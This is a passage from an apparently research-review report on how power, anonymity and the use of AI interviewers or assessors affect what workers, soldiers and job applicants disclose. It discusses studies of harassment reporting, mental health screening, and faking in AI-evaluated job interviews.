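The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are large partly because the starting rates are low. The control group had about 400 people, so 1.5% and 1.8% come to six or seven workers each. Comparing everyone who got direct questions with everyone who got garbled ones gives more stable estimates. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.9% to 5.7% with garbling, of sexual harassment from 2.8% to 7.7%, and of threats from 8.7% to 13.5%. By this measure, direct questions missed about two-thirds of the physical and sexual harassment that workers reported under garbling, and about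 a third of the threats.

The researchers also tried two simpler ways to make workers feel safe. Some interviewers first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies, and some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither change significantly increased reporting. Leaving out the team questions came closest, as reports of physical harassment rose by 2.8 points, but this could still be chance. The effects may have been weak because the interviewers called workers on numbers supplied by the company. A worker might reasonably assume that the caller knew who she was, even if the caller didn't ask about her team.

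Removing names may not hide who reported harassment when a company breaks down its results by team. Among teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. If a supervisor has harassed one person on his team and the company tells him that one person complained, he can tell who it was.

### Could garbling produce false reports?

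The "yes" answers that the system adds are false, but the researchers know how many there are and subtract them. Garbling might also lead workers to say "yes" when nothing happened, which is a harder problem. The experiment can't rule this out directly, because nobody knows the true rate of harassment by supervisors. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers make no false accusations, which they consider reasonable given the stigma and how very few workers report harassment when asked directly.

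Garbling added 4.4 to 4.8 points for all three kinds of harassment, even though threats are much more common than the other two and less embarrassing to report. This is worrying because the results would look much the same if about one worker in twenty had misunderstood the procedure and said "yes" by mistake.

Some workers did misunderstand it. They had on average less than seven years of schooling, and 8.8% of those in the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers repeated the analysis, counting all of these workers as answering "no" to every harassment question, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant. The confusion that the comprehension questions detect therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

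Differences between men and women are also evidence against the idea that garbling raised reports by confusing workers. It raised reports of threats by 12.2 points among men and 2.7 among women, though about the same share of each misunderstood the procedure. But men are also much more likely to become supervisors, so some might have used garbling to make false reports and get rid of a rival. If so, the effect should be concentrated among workers with at least eight years of schooling, which factories informally require for promotion. The researchers found no consistent pattern like this.

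Workers may also have responded to the reassuring tone of the explanation, which included the line "our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue". To test this, interviewers asked everyone directly, after the harassment questions, whether the supervisor had obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes". This suggests that they weren't just more trusting in general and that they noticed when the protection ended. The researchers admit they can't fully separate the effect of garbling from that of the reassurance.

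In a separate survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, conducted in their communities, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and 0%. These gaps make widespread underreporting plausible. They don't measure it exactly, because several people can witness the same incident, but they are hard to explain without some underreporting.

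*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which hard garbling got more of the truth out of participants than direct questions did. Some participants made false accusations, however, which biased the estimated effect slightly and persistently.

The garment researchers have since planned a larger experiment that addresses most of these doubts. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) say in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* that they have already replicated the main result twice, in a community survey and in a pilot. The new experiment will cover 5,377 workers and compare direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, using reassurances that are as similar as possible. If workers understand garbling and want the protection, in theory they should report more harassment at 20%. Similar results at both rates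 would be ambiguous, because workers might value even a little deniability. Interviewers will also ask whether an accident at the factory has killed anyone, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports. If garbling produces extra "yes" answers to that question as well, some of its effect on harassment reports is probably false too.

### Signed and anonymous ratings of managers

Garbling protects workers by making each complaint weak evidence, which also limits what the employer can do with it. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023) suggests that a recorded complaint could justify sending a manager to a training seminar, but that firing one would need further investigation. Garbling may therefore do little to encourage workers who stay silent because nothing ever changes.

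Ordinary anonymity has a similar drawback when employees rate their managers. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* reports that managers changed their behavior less after negative feedback that employees volunteered anonymously than after negative feedback with names attached. Making feedback mandatory reduced this difference. Perhaps managers can dismiss a few anonymous volunteers as people with a grudge, but can't do so as easily when everybody has to answer. Anonymity can therefore relieve defensive silence by making criticism safer to give, but it may worsen acquiescent silence by making criticism easier to ignore.

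People soften signed criticism even when they have nothing to fear from the person they are rating. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students playing a supervisor rated a fictitious subordinate's poor work more leniently when they expected to give the subordinate feedback. The students held the power, so they were presumably avoiding an awkward conversation. If employees rate their boss more highly when they have to sign, some of the difference is probably due to the same awkwardness rather than fear. To measure how much the boss's power adds, an experiment would need people to sign ratings of their own boss and of a comparable manager who has no say over them.

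Being accountable for a rating can make it more accurate. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle had 150 people watch videos of four trainers and rate their performance. Some rated anonymously, some were accountable for their accuracy, and some were accountable in a way meant to encourage appeasement. Those accountable for accuracy did better than anonymous raters on one of four measures, how well they distinguished between the trainers' overall performance. None of the raters had to work for the trainers afterwards. The result suggests that identifying raters harms their ratings when they expect to answer to the person rated, but may help somewhat when they expect to answer for their accuracy.

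### Telling an employer about distress

Employers also ask people how they are doing, often to help those who are struggling. *Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) compared what the same 90 Australian officers told their employer and an outside university. The officers first filled in the police force's own online screening, which wasn't anonymous and could lead to counselling by a police psychologist. Within six weeks they answered the same questions for the university, which promised not to give the employer any identifiable answers.

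The officers reported 76.3% as many symptoms to their employer as to the university. The difference was statistically significant for anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They also reported less depression and stress to their employer, but those differences could have been due to chance. Junior officers held back most, as one would expect if they had the least job security. Constables reported 65% of their symptoms to the employer, while inspectors and superintendents reported 82%.

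Officers with the most symptoms reported 70% of them to the employer, while those with the fewest reported 84%. Marshall and colleagues point out that because the people who most need help hide the most, an employer can't fix the problem by lowering the score at which it offers help. But some of this pattern could be chance. If the researchers sorted officers by their answers to the university, the group with the most symptoms would include people who happened to have a bad week when the university asked, and their earlier answers to the employer would look too low.

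The study has other weaknesses. All the officers answered the employer first, which may have made them more aware of their symptoms by the time the university asked. They also volunteered for both surveys, so the most guarded officers may be missing. The two surveys also differed in both who was asking and how much privacy they promised. The university promised that the employer wouldn't find out what officers had told it, but its survey wasn't strictly anonymous, because the researchers used staff numbers to match the two sets of answers.

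*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) kept the asker the same and changed only whether people gave their names. In early 2009, the researchers handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately to British troops in Iraq, and 611 of the 612 people they approached completed it. One version asked for name, date of birth, service number and addresses, and the other asked for no identifying information. The researchers promised everyone that commanders wouldn't see individual answers.

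Among those who gave their names, 1.7% had scores that indicated probable PTSD, compared with 4.8% of those who didn't. These percentages represent only five people and 15 people. Symptoms of common mental disorders were also less common among those who gave their names, at 18.1% compared with 22.9%, but that difference could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues find it puzzling that only PTSD shows a clear effect, and suggest that soldiers may see it as a greater sign of weakness.

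The soldiers' opinions about seeking help fit this suggestion. Of those who answered anonymously, 46.6% agreed that they would be seen as weak for seeking help, compared with 34.2% of those who gave their names. But about 41% of both groups said that seeking help would affect their career. Soldiers who gave their names were more guarded about admitting shame, but about as willing to say that the institution might penalize them, so it is hard to attribute the missing PTSD reports to fear of the army's power alone.

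People in both studies filled in questionnaires alone, so the results don't show what happens when an interviewer is present. The results may also not carry over to questions about job satisfaction, where employees judge their employer as well as describe themselves. Employees risk looking unfit for the job if they admit to anxiety, and disloyal if they admit to hating the job. They have less reason to distort their answers about life satisfaction, because people can be unhappy with life for reasons unrelated to work.

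### When a worker gains by sounding worse

Researchers have no outside record to check someone's reported anxiety against, just as they have none for opinions. A psychiatrist can interview the person, but the diagnosis still depends heavily on what the person chooses to say. Sick leave and resignations offer some evidence, but people sometimes come to work when they are miserable or leave jobs they like for better ones.

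Without such a check, a gap between two wellbeing scores could mean either that the troops who gave their names hid symptoms or that the anonymous troops exaggerated them. Fear and colleagues think hiding is more plausible because nobody benefits from exaggerating on an anonymous form, and they had told the troops that nobody would be referred for care. Marshall and colleagues make the same argument about the police. The argument holds for individual benefits but overlooks collective ones. Soldiers who think their unit is overstretched could exaggerate their stress, hoping the overall figures will bring reinforcements, and anonymity would make this safer.

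Anonymity may also make people careless. *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms* cites research in which anonymous respondents had inflated scores or felt less responsible for their answers. In Iraq, 16 people in the anonymous group left the question about their sex blank, while nobody in the named group did. They may have been careless or protecting themselves, since a woman in a small unit can be easy to identify.

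When answers aren't anonymous, a worker gains by overstating distress if the employer responds with leave, lighter duties or a transfer, and by hiding it if the employer responds by withholding a promotion or questioning their fitness for the job. Workers answering the same questionnaire can therefore have opposite incentives. Some of the British military staff interviewed for *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* worried both that personnel would mask their symptoms and that some would give misleading answers that made them look ill.

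These errors can cancel out in the average and still do harm. Suppose that 30 out of 100 employees are distressed. Ten of them hide it to protect their careers, and ten healthy colleagues claim to be distressed to get leave. The company measures a distress rate of 30%, which is correct, but a third of the people it offers help to don't need it, and a third of those who need it get no offer. Hard garbling would make it safer for the first ten to say "yes", but it would not stop the other ten from saying "yes" falsely.

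## What changes when the asker is a machine

People guard their answers because they are embarrassed in front of someone who may think less of them, or afraid of what someone may do. The British soldiers in Iraq who gave their names seemed to hold back more out of embarrassment than fear.

The argument's second premise is that a machine reduces embarrassment but not fear. Embarrassment depends largely on social presence, the feeling of being with someone who can form an opinion of you. A courier might find it easier to type into an app that she cried after her last shift than to tell a dispatcher. But if the company gives fewer shifts to couriers who seem to be struggling, she has as much to fear from typing it as from saying it. In Blair and colleagues' terms, the machine removes one social referent, the interviewer, but not the people who may read the answer later.

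If the premise is right, power should distort answers to a machine about as much as it distorts answers to a human, as in the invented courier figures from the first section (15 points against 17). Testing this takes four groups: a machine with power, a machine without it, a human with power, and a human without it. Researchers have mostly varied only whether the asker is a human or a machine.

### Disclosure on computer forms

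*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer forms with face-to-face interviews or paper forms. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. This means a typical person answering on a computer discloses more than about 63% of people answering in an interview or on paper. Without six outlying studies, the average was 0.21.

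Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the interviewer. The effect was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews but 0.20 compared with paper forms, which also involve no interviewer. The effect was about twice as large for sensitive questions as for others, as we would expect if computers reduce embarrassment.

The effect shrank over the years, though not steadily. It was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and lower still after that. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people were growing used to computers, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults. Computer forms had also come to look more like paper ones. Later research still finds that people admit more on computers than on paper, especially about highly sensitive behavior.

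The effect was largest among medical and psychiatric patients. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted this because other people's decisions heavily influence patients' lives, which may make patients more worried about the consequences of what they disclose. This result doesn't fit easily with the premise that a machine leaves that worry untouched, because the machine then shouldn't affect patients more than anyone else. One explanation is an "illusion of privacy", in which answers seem to disappear into the computer. The consequences remain, but people stop thinking about who can read their answers, so the second of Blair and colleagues' four conditions fails. Alternatively, patients may have known less about computers, or researchers may have asked them more embarrassing questions.

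The premise is therefore safe as a claim about actual consequences, but less so about what people have in mind when they answer. Couriers probably find the illusion harder to maintain with an app that assigns their shifts, because they see every day that the app acts on what it records.

### Believing that nobody is listening

In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 experiment, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether merely believing that a person is listening makes people more guarded. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health interview with a virtual human, an animated on-screen character that talks, nods and asks questions such as "How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?" They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and the others that a colleague in another room was operating it like a puppet and could see and hear them. Separately,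 they varied whether software or a person really operated it.

People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged, averaging 16.5 compared with 18.6. They also scored slightly lower on a scale of impression management, which counts agreement with implausibly flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions", though that difference only just reached significance. Who really operated the character made no difference to either score. One participant in the puppet group complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

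These results come from questionnaires people filled in after the interview, so they don't show what anyone disclosed. They also cover only 154 people. The researchers dropped participants who wrongly identified who controlled the character, which may have created differences between the two remaining groups. But *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites a related 2014 article in which people disclosed more personal details when they thought the character was automated.

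The researchers promised both groups anonymity, so neither had much to fear. The experiment therefore supports the premise's claim about embarrassment but doesn't test its claim about consequences. Gratch and colleagues also describe an older survey technique that comes a little closer to testing the latter. An interviewer asks the question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on paper and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way even though they know somebody will open the envelope later.

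The relief may not last. Gratch and colleagues mention research in which patients gave more socially desirable answers the longer they dealt with a virtual human, while patients using a text-based system gave fewer. This could matter for an app that asks the same couriers every week how they are.

### Soldiers, a form and a virtual interviewer

Lucas and colleagues come closest to comparing the two reasons in the same people. In 2013, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan answered questions about three symptoms of PTSD in three ways. They filled in the official form, which goes into a soldier's health record and can affect job placements and security clearances. They also filled in an anonymized version on a computer. Finally, they talked to a virtual interviewer, alone in a private room, after the researchers told them nobody was observing and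 the recording would stay with the research team.

The 24 soldiers reported a total of 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymized form and 19 to the virtual interviewer. The sample is too small to conclude from the similar totals on the two forms that consequences hardly matter. The published statistics imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 fewer symptoms per soldier on the anonymized form to about 0.5 more, and 0.5 is also roughly the gap between the anonymized form and the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger study in which soldiers reported two to four times as many symptoms when they answered anonymously. That study is also limited, because it compared soldiers who volunteered for the anonymous form with everyone who had filled in the official one.

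The forms had no human listener either, so removing one can't explain why the virtual interviewer worked. Lucas and colleagues think it worked by building rapport, with nods, follow-up questions and remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that". If so, social presence can encourage disclosure as well as inhibit it, and a machine may be able to provide some of that encouragement without making people feel judged.

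The wording and scoring of the questions may also explain part of the gap. The official form asked for a yes or no about the past month. The interviewer asked, "Can you tell me about any bad dreams you've had", which makes it easier to mention one, and two coders then decided whether the answer counted as a yes. In a second study, with 126 current and former service members, the anonymized form used the interviewer's wording. The gap shrank to 1.21 symptoms against 1.05, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone in both studies filled in the anonymized form before talking to the interviewer, so they also had more time to remember symptoms before the interview.

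The virtual interviewer had no power over anyone in either study. No one knows what the soldiers would have told the same friendly character if the army had kept the recording on file.

### Interviewers built on language models

Newer AI interviewers can follow up on almost anything a person says. Researchers have mostly measured how comfortable people feel with them. Comfort is easier to measure than candor, but people can feel comfortable and still not answer candidly.

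Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, had an AI phone 104 members of an American survey panel. Seventy picked up. Of those, 29 hung up during the introduction, which disclosed that the caller was an AI, and 30 finished the survey. In a follow-up call from a human interviewer a few days later, most participants said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. The people who most disliked the idea had probably hung up already, which would inflate that result, though some participants may have found it awkward to tell a human interviewer that they preferred a machine.

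In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues used a voice bot to interview 15 university students about their use of AI tools, and then a researcher asked the students about the experience. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Others put in less effort, and one "didn't feel the need to delve deeper". Trust in the bot depended on what the students thought was at stake. Several brought up job interviews unprompted, and some thought an employer who used a bot for them would seem not to care. These students were thinking about the organization behind the bot, which fits this report's premise, but they were only imagining the job interviews.

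Larger studies lack a human interviewer for comparison. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration, randomly assigning them to voice, text or a choice of the two. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary questionnaire. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 450 people talk to one of five AI interviewers and rate their comfort. These ratings can show which AI people like best, but not whether they would rather talk to a person.

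*MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) reports a difference in candor. Ten researchers took part in both human and AI interviews that followed the same outline, and they gave franker views on academic integrity in the AI interviews. The sample is very small, and the finding rests on a reading of the transcripts, with no record of what the researchers really thought or did. Liu and Yu also compared 121 AI interviews with 1,271 media interviews, but they measured qualities such as richness and coherence. The comparison would reveal little about candor anyway, because guests on a news program also have an audience to worry about.

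None of these studies randomly assigned people to a human or a language model and compared how much they disclosed. The older results may not carry over to language models. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more but also to give slightly more socially desirable answers. A machine that talks like a person may bring back some of the embarrassment that a plain form removes.

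### Why people also lie more to machines

If people care less about what a machine thinks of them, they may also find it easier to cheat it. Across four studies, *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that customers were more inclined to behave unethically toward AI and robots than toward human staff, because they expected to feel less guilty. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the difference.

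Kim and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that people behaved differently toward the machine because they thought it was less likely to catch them. This makes the study some of the better evidence for the second premise.

Embarrassment usually tempts people to hide the truth, while guilt discourages them from lying. A machine seems to weaken both, so its effect on honesty depends on whether the person would gain by lying. Suppose a courier delivers an order late. If she got lost and the reason has no consequences for her, she may admit it more readily to the app than to a dispatcher. But if the company pays for time spent waiting at restaurants, she may also find it easier to tell the app, falsely, that the kitchen was slow. Research on consumers has found that people tell AI agents more lies for material gain but fewer to make themselves look good.

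In one field study and four scenario experiments reported in *Unethical consumer behavior following artificial intelligence agent encounters*, people behaved worse toward an AI presented as a servant than toward one presented as a partner, because they found it easier to excuse themselves. The effect was weaker when other people could see what they did. Neither role fits an AI that sets someone's shifts, and people may feel differently about deceiving a machine that has power over them. They could feel even less guilty if they think it treats them unfairly.

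This makes it risky to treat more disclosure as more honesty, as much of the research on computer forms does. That assumption is reasonable when an admission is embarrassing and brings no reward, as with the soldiers' confidential answers, but not when an employer offers leave to distressed workers. If a company replaces its human interviewer with a chatbot and reported distress goes up, some of the increase may come from distressed people who had been too ashamed to admit it, and some from healthy people who now find it easier to claim they are unwell.

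### The same chatbot asking for a study and for an employer

Suppose a warehouse worker has used illegal drugs in the past year, and his employer dismisses people who use them. A chatbot asks him whether he has, as part of an anonymous university study. A month later, the same chatbot asks him the same question, word for word, on behalf of his employer, and he is logged in under his own name.

| Condition for sensitivity bias | University study | Employer |
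|---|---|---|
| He has someone in mind | Perhaps the researchers, or only himself | His manager |
| He thinks they can infer his answer | No, if he believes the promise of anonymity | Yes |
| He thinks they prefer a particular answer | Probably not | Yes, a "no" |
| He expects the wrong answer to cost something | At most some shame | His job |

The chatbot stayed the same, but all four conditions changed. No human is listening either time, so he should feel about equally little embarrassment while answering. If he says "yes" to the university and "no" to his employer, it is probably because of what his employer might do.

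The example changes every condition at once, so it can't show which one made him lie. Changing them separately would help. If the university recorded his name but promised never to share it, he would be traceable, but only to people who have no wish to punish him. If the employer used the chatbot but received only totals, his manager would still want a "no" and would still dismiss him for a "yes", but couldn't find out what he had said. If he became honest in that case, he had lied because his answer could be traced to him. A researcher could repeat each version with a human interviewer to see whether the chatbot reduces any of these differences. That would test the second premise directly, and similar comparisons would be useful for job interviews and for workers deciding whether to speak up to an AI boss.

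He might also tell his employer the truth by mistake. The chatbot could ask about his weekend, sympathize about his back pain and then bring up drugs, and by then he might have stopped thinking about his manager. He would answer candidly because, in his mind, the first or second condition no longer held, and he could still lose his job over it. Weisband and Kiesler worried about this in 1996 and suggested that computer forms might need stronger warnings than paper ones to give people the same sense of risk. An employer that gave such a warning would probably get fewer honest answers, so it has a reason to leave it out.

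## How people present themselves to an AI that judges them

A job applicant, like the warehouse worker answering his employer's chatbot, could end up without a job because of a wrong answer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of American firms now use AI tools in recruitment. Hiring is therefore where researchers have most often studied how people answer an AI that can change their prospects.

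### Honest self-promotion and invention

*Impression Management and Faking in Job Interviews* (Bourdage, Roulin and Levashina, 2017) defines impression management in interviews as behavior people use to influence how others see them. An applicant might flatter the interviewer, play up her qualifications or make excuses for a bad year.

Some self-presentation is truthful. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* separates honest impression management, such as stressing skills you really have, from the deceptive kind, also called faking. Faking includes hiding damaging facts, paying insincere compliments, and exaggerating or inventing skills. Suppose the courier applies for a desk job and describes how she once rerouted six orders around a flooded street. She is promoting herself honestly if this happened, but if she made it up, she is doing what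 researchers call "extensive image creation".

Strictly speaking, only faking is a loss of candor. The true flood story matches what she believes, even if she leaves out the two orders she lost that day. But an employer who hears only flattering stories can still get the wrong idea of her, even if they are all true.

According to *Once an Impression Manager, Always an Impression Manager?*, people who code interviews for researchers generally can't distinguish honest from deceptive impression management. Most studies therefore ask the applicants afterwards, with statements such as "I invented some situations or accomplishments that did not really occur." This question is itself sensitive, so if applicants say they faked less with an AI, they may have faked less, or they may just be less willing to admit it.

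### What people think an AI rewards

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, that tested whether people describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor said they would work more analytically (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitively (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a human.

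Another experiment included a baseline. Some participants first described how they approach tasks with no mention of any assessment, while others did so for an AI or a human assessor. The groups rated themselves as follows:

| Assessor | Average analytical score (1–7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.42 |
| Human | 5.60 |
| AI | 5.85 |

The researchers asked everyone again at least four days later, this time always with an assessor. About 200 people had no assessor the first time and an AI assessor the second, and their average rose from 5.39 to 5.87. Because the same people answered both times, differences between the groups can't explain the change.

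The experiment by Goergen and colleagues is one of the few on judgment by AI that includes people nobody was judging. People distorted their answers by 0.43 points when an AI assessed them, compared with 0.18 when a human did. But the researchers chose to measure analytical thinking because they expected people to associate it with AI. If the question had been about warmth or charm, people might have distorted their answers more for a human assessor.

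We also can't tell how many of these people were being dishonest. Someone who says "I would figure things out logically" may really intend to do so if an AI is grading the task. A ranking exercise avoids this problem. Nearly 1,800 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They were told, truthfully, that the result would determine whether they could join a research pool. The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical attributes, so the total could range from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom). The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a person. The same attributes can't accurately describe someone in two different orders, so at least one of the groups was slanting its answers.

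Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. To test this, they asked some participants to consider whether the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and to write down reasons. Their median was 20, the same as under a human assessor, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In another experiment, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then described themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people assessed by a human did.

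These two experiments are close to a direct test of the third of Blair and colleagues' conditions for sensitivity bias, the belief that whoever receives the answer prefers a particular one. The algorithm, the prize and the chance of being found out stayed the same. Only the participants' idea of what the algorithm wanted changed, and their answers changed with it. (The instruction about emotions was blunt enough that some people may have taken it as a hint.)

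People assessed by an AI have to guess which answers it prefers, and they can guess wrong, whereas the preferred answer on the courier's satisfaction survey is obvious. For example, applicants could hide their empathy from an employer's AI that is looking for it. In exploratory results, people facing an AI also put less emphasis on creativity, effort, and ethical and social considerations than people facing a human did.

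Adding a human helps only partly. When 2,370 people did the ranking exercise, the median was 19 among those told that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues posted two versions of an advertisement for an event-planning job on the freelance platform Upwork. The 278 applicants described themselves as more analytical when the advertisement named an AI assessor (4.41, against 4.02 for the other version), but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment and the difference only just reached significance. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring test whose maker didn't tell them who or what would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their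 behavior more, though the correlation was only 0.12. More suspicious people may also differ in other ways, which is the same weakness as in Tannenberg's comparison of Africans who did and didn't suspect that a survey came from the government.

Small changes in how people describe themselves can still affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 for analytical thinking, 27% of participants in the baseline experiment would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them would probably have moved above 6 anyway, because people's answers vary from week to week.

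### Do applicants invent more for an AI?

Ranking yourself as more logical than you are is a mild distortion. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people fake outright more often when an AI judges them.

For *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) had 124 people record spoken answers in a mock interview and told half of them that a computer would evaluate the recordings. That half reported less faking, but they also gave shorter answers and felt they had less chance to show what they could do. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025), a field study of 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers, also found that interviewees invented less when AI helped to assess the interviews.

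Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, again including Suen, found the opposite in *From Opacity to Transparency*. In their first experiment, 466 people recorded video answers for a managerial job, including what they would do about a mistake that nobody else had noticed. Those who expected an AI to evaluate them reported making up more than those who expected a human, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Their reported honest self-promotion was lower by the same amount, so they seem to have replaced some of their true stories with false ones rather than simply trying harder in every way.

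The same team then tested people applying for paid work. They hired online workers to write a short article for $3, then invited them to apply for a two-hour task that paid $50. A total of 398 people recorded an interview. Expecting an AI evaluator raised reported invention by 0.42 points, nearly the same as before.

| Participants | Setting | Measure of faking | Effect of AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
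| 124, mostly German students | Mock interview | Own reports | Less faking |
| 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers | Field study | Own reports and interviewers' impressions | Less invention |
| 466 online participants | Simulated interview with a $4 bonus | Own reports | More invention |
| 398 online workers | Interview for a $50 task | Own reports and outside raters | More invention |

Lakhiwal and colleagues did the most to check what applicants told them. They had 398 outside raters each read one applicant's article, watch the same person's interview, and judge how much the applicant had embellished. The raters saw more embellishment in interviews for the AI (3.55 against 2.92 out of 7), so applicants facing an AI probably did embellish more and weren't just more willing to admit it. The raters also scored each interview on 14 signs of a credible story, such as specific details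 and spontaneous corrections. Applicants who admitted inventing more tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.13, so these signs would be little help in catching an individual liar.

These two larger experiments deserve more weight than the mock interviews with students as evidence of how applicants present themselves to an AI they know nothing about. Even so, most applicants reported inventing very little. In the first experiment, applicants with an AI evaluator averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 (no invention) to 7.

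The disagreement probably has several causes. The students who faced a computer spoke for less time, so they had less opportunity to make things up. In Suen and Hung's study, AI only assisted with the assessment, so interviewees still had a person to convince. System design also matters. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), Suen and Hung gave real job applicants different versions of an AI video interview and found that some increased deceptive impression management while others reduced it. There may be no general answer to whether people lie more to an AI that judges them.

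All these studies compare an AI judge with a human judge, so they can't show how much an AI's power adds to faking. The closest thing to a test of power is a follow-up in which Lakhiwal and colleagues tripled the bonus for a good interview from $4 to $12. The amount people invented didn't change significantly. Perhaps embellishment depends more on whether anything is at stake than on how much, or perhaps $12 is still too little to matter.

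### What explaining the criteria changed

Lakhiwal and colleagues also told some applicants how the AI would evaluate them. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, these applicants learned that the system would look at facial expressions, keywords and the sentiment of their words, and would rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. The explanation reduced stress, and it reduced invention to about the level seen with a human evaluator, both in the simulated interviews and among the applicants for the $50 task. Explaining the criteria made no difference when the evaluator was human.

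This can be true even if people shade their answers toward what they think the evaluator wants, because applicants who know nothing about the criteria still know that the employer wants someone impressive. Lakhiwal described them as "throwing the kitchen sink" at the evaluator. They may feel the need for a story about everything, whereas someone who expects to be rated on teamwork can pick one true story about it. Companies often keep quiet about their criteria because they expect that applicants would shade their answers more if they knew them.

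Applicants might also have gamed the stated criteria, for instance by smiling at the camera, which the questions about invented stories wouldn't detect. The AI's scores in the first experiment give some evidence on this. It used facial expressions to rate each applicant's "affinity", a mix of traits such as politeness and trustworthiness. Applicants who had read the explanation averaged 56.8 out of 100, the same as those who expected a human. Those who faced the AI without an explanation, the group that embellished most, averaged the highest score, 61.4. So the applicants who knew about the facial analysis don't seem to have performed for it.

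Another possibility is that the explanation made the AI look harder to fool. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) reports that applicants are more inclined to fake with an AI interviewer, partly because of how well they think an AI can detect faking compared with a human, and that a warning from a senior executive changes the effect. A system described as reading faces might sound like a lie detector. If so, applicants became more honest because they were more afraid of getting caught. This explanation differs from Kim and colleagues' finding that customers cheat machines because they expect to feel less guilty, though both could be true.

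If applicants assumed the AI couldn't spot embellishment, they were right. The system didn't penalize it, according to the University of Georgia, but human evaluators generally did.

### An AI that asks and a human who decides

In most of these experiments the AI was the judge, but in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) it only asked the questions. The study covered all 70,884 applications that a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines received for 48 job postings between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The remaining applicants could choose between the two.

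The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience, career goals and willingness to work changing shifts. At the start of each call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter considered the results with the interview recording and transcript.

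A recruiter made the decision on every applicant, whether a machine or a person asked the questions, so a bad answer had the same consequences either way. This is the situation in the argument's second premise, with real jobs at stake.

The separation isn't complete, because in the human interviews the recruiter who asked the questions also made the decision. Applicants in the AI group were therefore talking both to a machine and to an interviewer that couldn't reject them, while those in the human group were talking to the person who could. To tell these two effects apart, the researchers would have needed a group whose human interviewer passed the recording to another recruiter to make the decision.

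AI interviews increased the share of applicants who received job offers by 12%, from 8.70% in the human-interviewed group to 9.73%. They also increased the share who started a job by 18% and the share who were still in it a month later by 17%. In the current version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

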